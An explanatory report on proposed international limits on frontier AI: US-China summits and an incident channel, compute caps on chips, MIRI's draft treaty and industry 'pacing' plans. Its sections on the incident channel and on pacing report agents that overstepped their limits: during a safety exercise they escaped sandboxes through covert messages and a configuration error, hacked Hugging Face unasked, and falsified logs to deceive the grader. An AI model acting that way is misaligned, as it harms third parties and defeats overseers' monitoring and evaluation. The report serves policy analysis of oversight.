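# Agreed limits on AI deployment and international oversight of AI chips and safety testing

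## What would be limited, and what governments have agreed so far

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to restrict how companies and governments build or use the most capable AI systems, and give each state a way to check that the others comply. No such agreement is in force. Researchers and campaigners have written detailed drafts, and the presidents of the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading AI developers, have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. So far the two governments have issued a few sentences about keeping humans in control, held a series of meetings and planned a hotline.

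### Training, deployment and compute

A limit could apply to training a model or to inference. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output is good. Later rounds that change a finished model, for instance to make it better at writing software, also count as training. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which can be anything from a one-line answer to a week of work on a programming task.

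Deployment is putting a model to use. It is external when a company sells or gives the public access to the model, and internal when the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. An agreement that covered only external deployment would miss any model that a company kept for itself. In spring 2026, for example, the US company Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, whose capabilities people in industry and government likened to an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

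Training and inference both use computing work, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. States could likewise use a threshold to trigger a report or an inspection, or they could make it a limit that nobody may exceed.

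A limit on compute soon becomes a question about chips, because large training runs need so many of them. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a single H100 would need 10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. If they averaged 40 per cent of their peak, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days and 100,000 would need about 29. A developer that wants to finish quickly therefore needs tens of thousands of chips, and buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

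Most proposals put their controls on chips, mainly because the other ingredients of a model are hard to police. Algorithms are ideas that spread through papers and the people who know them, while data and trained models are files that are easy to copy. A chip is a physical object that inspectors can count, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips also matter after training. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* mentions that they provide the capacity both to train AI systems and to operate them. However, counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, because the same hardware can train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) or run a customer-service bot.

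US export controls provide some evidence that restricting access to chips can slow AI development. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in third countries. The newest restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The same article also includes evidence that the controls have limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, and the Chinese company Alibaba said it was training its next flagship model on its own chips. But one state imposes export controls on another without its consent, whereas an agreement would require both states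 to accept a count of their own chips, which nobody has tried.

### Rules, an administrator and checks

Any agreement of this kind needs three parts: rules, a body to administer them, and technical checks, or verification, that the parties are complying. The rules might limit the size of training runs or ban the release of a model that has failed a safety test. The administering body receives each party's declarations, updates the thresholds as the technology changes and hears complaints. For verification, inspectors might visit data centres or repeat a developer's safety tests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follows this pattern. It forbids most states to make nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency administers the safeguards, and the agency's inspectors account for nuclear material.

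Limits and oversight are of little use without each other. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP cannot be enforced if nobody can measure training runs, and inspectors cannot use a data centre's records to identify a breach until the parties have agreed what counts as one.

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. China's president, Xi Jinping, appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel, and both sides sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024 to follow up. Four people who attended the Swiss meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to talk about AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese delegation treated the worry as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards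 that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

The talks still led to one joint position. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point.

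The published sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times later described it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A state could let AI watch for incoming missiles, rank targets and recommend a response and still comply, as long as a person decides whether to use the weapons. It also did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want. Its value lay mostly in showing that the two governments could agree on the same wording about AI. Sullivan saw it that way too, calling it "a breaking of the seal".

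Little followed for more than a year. Sullivan urged the incoming administration of Donald Trump to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over the AI model Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. A senior official said the form of the channel was still undecided.

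### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced the first standing arrangements on AI between China and the United States. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two points.

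The American text calls the arrangement the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for systems that far surpass humans at nearly everything, but the dialogue also covers other AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint, and Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

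The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two countries' economic teams had agreed on it in talks from 20 to 23 September, under their existing trade mechanism, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge. The two sides had already held a first session by then, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The link to trade helps because He and Bessent meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs, so either side can trade it for something else or delay it.

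How the incident channel will work is still largely undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts by itself over many steps, accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. In one such case, nearly 700 agents running on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to be used only for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

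A hotline does not limit AI training or deployment. It is used after something has gone wrong, and each government decides for itself whether to use it. According to Triolo, each government would first need a domestic system that obliges its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably give the job to dedicated technical staff. They would then have a working example of a shared definition and of companies reporting to the state, both of which a limit on training or deployment would also require.

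Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship would allow. In McGuire's view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation on AI harder.

### The Shenzhen talks, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations somewhat before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have moved the dialogue from general risks to the methods companies and governments use to look for them.

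Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed do not match. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's remark, not as a joint commitment. The only agreement it reported was an action plan for the overall relationship. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xinhua's account did not mention pre-release testing.

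The American version went further. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), this was a departure for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but no details followed on what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific the same day, telling CNBC that both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human ...", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

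If Bessent's account is right, this understanding is much broader than the one from Lima because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. Its standing is much weaker, though. The Lima sentence appeared in the White House's readout, and China's summary echoed it. VOA reported that the Shenzhen understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so the public evidence for it is a television interview with one of the two parties. TechRadar observed that the governments have yet to settle which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned in the VOA report that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

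Another session of the dialogue was due before the end of November. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as the 27th, but neither government appears to have published a result. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year, but frequent meetings do not guarantee quick agreements. The two militaries have also been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, a subject far more familiar to them than AI, and progress has been slow because US officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

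### What the record lacks

The two statements on human control are the only rules in this record, and both concern what armed forces may leave to a machine. Neither covers the size of the models a company may train or the tests a model must pass before release. The governments have announced no numerical limit in FLOP or chips, and no capability level at which a developer would have to stop. A dialogue under two trade negotiators serves as the administering body. The governments have announced no checks: no inspections of data centres, no declarations of how many AI chips each country holds or where they are, and no way of monitoring even the military understanding.

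Chips came up in November, but as a matter of trade and rivalry. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reports that a US rule further restricting China's access to chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met, and that Beijing's readout did not mention chip controls. Trump said the next day that China should get only "older chips", and that selling it none would be fine too. An accounting of chips would therefore have to begin with the subject that stalled the Swiss talks in 2024.

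## The case for a treaty that halts frontier development

Some researchers propose a treaty under which the United States and China would stop training more capable general-purpose models, and keep everyone else from doing so, until there is good evidence that such models would be safe. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The plan depends on an accounting of chips that neither government has yet offered.

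### Why limit what goes into a model

The argument starts from the fact that developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can read the numbers that training produces well enough to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot reliably stop users from coaxing forbidden answers out of models, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. They expect alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, to be much harder for a superintelligence. Developers might also get only one attempt, because people could not correct a system that had already overpowered them.

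The argument doesn't require certainty about any of this. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The draft treats even a 10 per cent chance as intolerable, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

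MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft agreement limits compute instead of banning dangerous capabilities directly. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. But the developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that safety tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for.

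Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because a model trained with better data and algorithms can beat one that used more compute. MIRI accepts this but still argues for a low compute limit. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison holds only if there is a cliff, and someone who doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence, or who expects alignment to improve along with capability, might favour slowing development rather than halting it.

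The argument also supports a treaty rather than a national law. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but let other countries continue, the pause might gain a couple of years.

### The fifteen articles

Article I forbids the parties to build superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, enforcement depends on those limits.

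Article III creates a coalition with an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus. A technical body runs the system from day to day and can change the limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits, but its council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and most decisions need only a majority. A council of two reflects who leads in AI and can act quickly when its members agree, but either member can block a measure aimed at itself.

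Article IV contains the training limits:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised inspection and use only techniques on an approved list. A US and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, except where the technical body makes an exemption, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
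- Models that predate the agreement have their own limit: nobody may give them more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, meaning further training that changes a finished model.

The post-training limit exists because the draft does not try to recall old models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. People could keep using these models and companies could keep selling access to them, but nobody could give them a major upgrade.

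Article V gives the parties 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast enough connections or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might have a cluster of that size. Owners keep their chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely.

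Article VI extends the tracking to newly made chips and sets a presumption against selling them to countries outside the treaty. Article VII covers checks on how chips are being used and requires owners to switch off any that inspectors cannot check adequately. Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Article X covers intelligence sharing, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Articles XI, XII and XV deal with disputes, enforcement (including force as a last resort) and withdrawal. Article XIII allows the technical body to test newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change. Article XIV covers amendments and provides for a review conference every three years.

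The draft limits training much more tightly than inference. Scher and colleagues chose this partly because inspectors can tell whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an old one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence research themselves. Models have improved a great deal in the more than a year since then. If a model can do AI research, people could use unrestricted inference to make progress, and Scher and colleagues agree that a treaty would then have to control both training and inference.

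### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unregistered chips makes sense only alongside the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing each training limit by that rate gives the time needed to reach it:

| Limit | Seconds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (report and seek approval) | 1.25 × 10^6 | about two weeks |
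| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 1.25 × 10^7 | nearly five months |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 1.25 × 10^8 | about four years |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the table. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer using 8-bit numbers would reach the limits in about half the time.

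The owner of a small unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to complete a banned training run. The post-training ban is easier to break than the training ban, because sixteen chips could give an old model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training in five months, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers.

Someone could also try to combine many small clusters, such as fifty groups of sixteen chips, each legal by itself. These could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they could share one training run efficiently. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites. But some of that research already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind developers trained large models across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between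 chips, without a notable loss of performance. The sixteen-chip limit will therefore become less effective as such methods improve, unless inspectors can find small sites, which a later section discusses.

### Why other proposals set other caps

Other proposals that would limit compute use very different numbers:

| Proposal | Report or seek approval | Ceiling on training | Limit on hardware or speed |
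|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not fixed | Not fixed; 10^25 FLOP given as an example | Not fixed; 10^20 FLOP per second given as an example |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^27 FLOP | Run no model faster than 10^20 FLOP per second |

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap on training compute a thousand times as high as MIRI's. No developer had trained a model that large when the proposal appeared in March 2025. Aguirre's cap also has a different purpose from MIRI's. It is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and other laws would govern systems below it. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any resulting harm and would need a licence based on evidence of safety.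 Aguirre concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent systems that match humans in every area.

Scher and colleagues want to halt frontier development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because they fear it could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. They also don't trust regulators to recognise a safe system, so they have no other safeguard that would justify a higher cap.

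Aguirre also limits how fast a model may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, because a system that thinks much faster than people is hard to supervise. The MIRI draft sets no comparable limit on running existing models, but its technical body may restrict chip speeds if inspectors need that to tell permitted from prohibited work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mainly on building the tools for a pause, such as chips that stop working after a set number of operations. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a typical figure from regulatory proposals but leave the actual number to an expert panel, which would revise it as algorithms improve. Aguirre would also support *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to put all frontier development under a single international body, but thinks it would take even more political will.

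### Is the cap too low?

The most common complaint about MIRI's cap is that it is far below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, and none had caused a catastrophe. MIRI itself wrote that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A ban on training models with even a tenth of GPT-4's compute therefore looks excessive.

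MIRI's main reply is that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a more capable model each year. By one widely used estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI believes the recent trend is faster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At a threefold annual improvement, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP about fifteen months later. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and by then its cap would permit models that would have taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025.

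That justifies a roughly tenfold margin between the cap and the largest training runs, but the actual margin is larger, out of caution. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the compute used in training to a model's error when predicting unseen text. These laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and nobody knows what level of error corresponds to the ability to do AI research. MIRI says that its cap is a guess and that negotiators should study the number much more closely.

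A low cap also makes the treaty harder to police. MIRI notes that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000. The smaller run would cost around a million dollars, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. MIRI chose to give this problem little weight. Negotiators might well give it more, because a higher limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would leave far fewer organisations able to break it. A higher limit would reduce the safety margin but improve the chance of catching violations, and nobody knows how much of that margin they could safely give up.

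### The ban on research

A compute cap would not stop progress by itself. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained under a cap. If these gains cut the compute needed threefold each year, a task that now takes 16 chips would take about five after one year and two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

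Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a faster training method invented for drug discovery might also work for a chatbot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how to police such rules, does not settle where to draw it.

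Enforcement would begin with technical staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise violations, while US and Chinese officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues doubt that a large secret project would escape notice, but they are less confident that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be detected.

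The United States already has a law similar to a ban on AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, in which most people publish openly and the knowledge has many harmless uses.

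Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. This comparison depends on a forecast. The new powers would exist as soon as the treaty came into force, whereas the danger they guard against depends on superintelligence being possible soon and on someone managing to control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards, but a state that already monitors its researchers closely would have little reason to welcome these safeguards.

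### What a halt would cost, and for how long

The draft also lists other drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable models, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Users would keep today's models and could still get new systems for particular tasks. Aguirre expects these systems to provide much of what people want from AI, including medical advances. But a halt might last decades, and nobody can say what discoveries better general-purpose models would have led to in that time.

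The size of the loss depends on when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work, among other conditions. Finke observes that such conditions are hard to verify, while one that everyone can verify, such as a fixed date, may have little to do with the remaining danger. Companies that want to resume training would also lobby to have the conditions declared met. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety to require.

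A halt may also become less stable the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rivals whose stock of compute keeps growing. The more compute a cheater has, the sooner a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In one example, cooperation holds for only 18.9 months. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism applies to the MIRI draft, which allows chip production to continue. Article VI lets the council cap annual production for this reason. The council would probably have to use that power to keep a halt going for decades.

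### Waiting for political will

Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign. They wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop AI development, and the abstract of their July 2026 conference version still says that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after an alarming near miss or a surge of public pressure. There is some public support to build on. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

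Under the proposal, the two countries would work towards the treaty in stages. They would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, before bringing the full treaty into force and inviting other countries to join.

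The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 fit the early part of this plan. No agreement yet covers the plan's exchange of data on chips and training runs, which a compute cap would need. Going in stages also conflicts with the paper's reasons for urgency. According to the paper, each year of delay puts more chips into the world, gives states more time to build secret facilities and produces models whose everyday use may need controls too. A treaty reached slowly would therefore need tougher checks than those in the paper's draft.

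## The case for slowing development and release in steps

Many people who build frontier models want to keep building them, but more slowly and under limits that tighten when danger signs appear, which they call pacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Amodei would let companies keep training models far above MIRI's cap, as long as they take enough time to make each one safe and outside evaluators confirm it.

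### Why slow down now

One of Amodei's two reasons is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies are using it to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Mild forms have existed for years. Anthropic, for example, has long used models to write code for filtering training data. In the extreme form, each model would build its successor without any person intervening or understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. People need time to study a new model, and if each model shortens the work of making the next, a company could move on before anyone understands the last one.

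The other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its public products carry, according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). The AI agents taking the test were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, but they left messages for one another in a software repository that the sandboxes shared, and escaped through a configuration error. Although nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, they hacked it together because they believed they would find some of the answers there. They then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's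 *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month and paused its testing while it strengthened the sandboxes. Chief executive Sam Altman called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio objects that the essay never explains where this forecast comes from, and that the agents were in a test environment with safeguards turned off. Both points are fair. The incident does show, more narrowly, that agents attacked a real company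 to get a better test score and that a leading developer's containment failed to stop them. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these failures directly. Amodei believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

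### From a staff petition to a three-step plan

The idea already had wide support inside the industry. On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies released a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. An early version of its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total later passed 1,300. Altman did not sign, but said the same day that the industry might have to pace itself.

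The petition asks for the means to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown, on the grounds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It shows that employees of rival companies share the worry, but it doesn't identify which limit a government should adopt.

Amodei's September essay proposes a three-step plan. The first step is embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. There is a precedent in finance, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

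Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

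The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's, as far as verification allows. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a US law and announces several measures at Anthropic. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

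The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before releasing it, and also when they start to train it or use it internally. They would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
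- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block models that reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

The fourth and fifth principles would tighten as AI advances. Blocking a model has a loose precedent. Earlier in 2026, the US government cited national security to stop the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Standard reports that both companies complied voluntarily until officials reversed the orders.

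Anthropic's own measures are more modest than the proposed law. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to use the time to protect the model's files against theft and to improve alignment, and it may wait longer if that work isn't ready. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. It will also try out waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI, though it may use the model for safety and security research during that time.

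### Limits tied to capability

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want an evolving limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

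Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei, who wants time to align AI. They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A limit of this kind would therefore still apply after researchers had solved alignment.

They suggest measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI has started to publish its own figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would verify it or what would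 happen to a company that broke it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal relies on standards that companies share and gives governments no particular role.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the government to prepare now so that it can slow AI later. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, explains the institute's reasoning. They are unsure how close companies are to automating AI research and how dangerous that would be, so they look for measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. The plan sets thresholds that would trigger a shift of resources, leaving the more burdensome steps until there is more reason to take them. Fist and Khan think that with good preparation, capabilities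 might even advance faster than they do today while the risks remain manageable.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten had already proposed a treaty with a conditional limit in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Large training runs would be legal unless the institutes intervened, whereas the MIRI draft makes them illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption.

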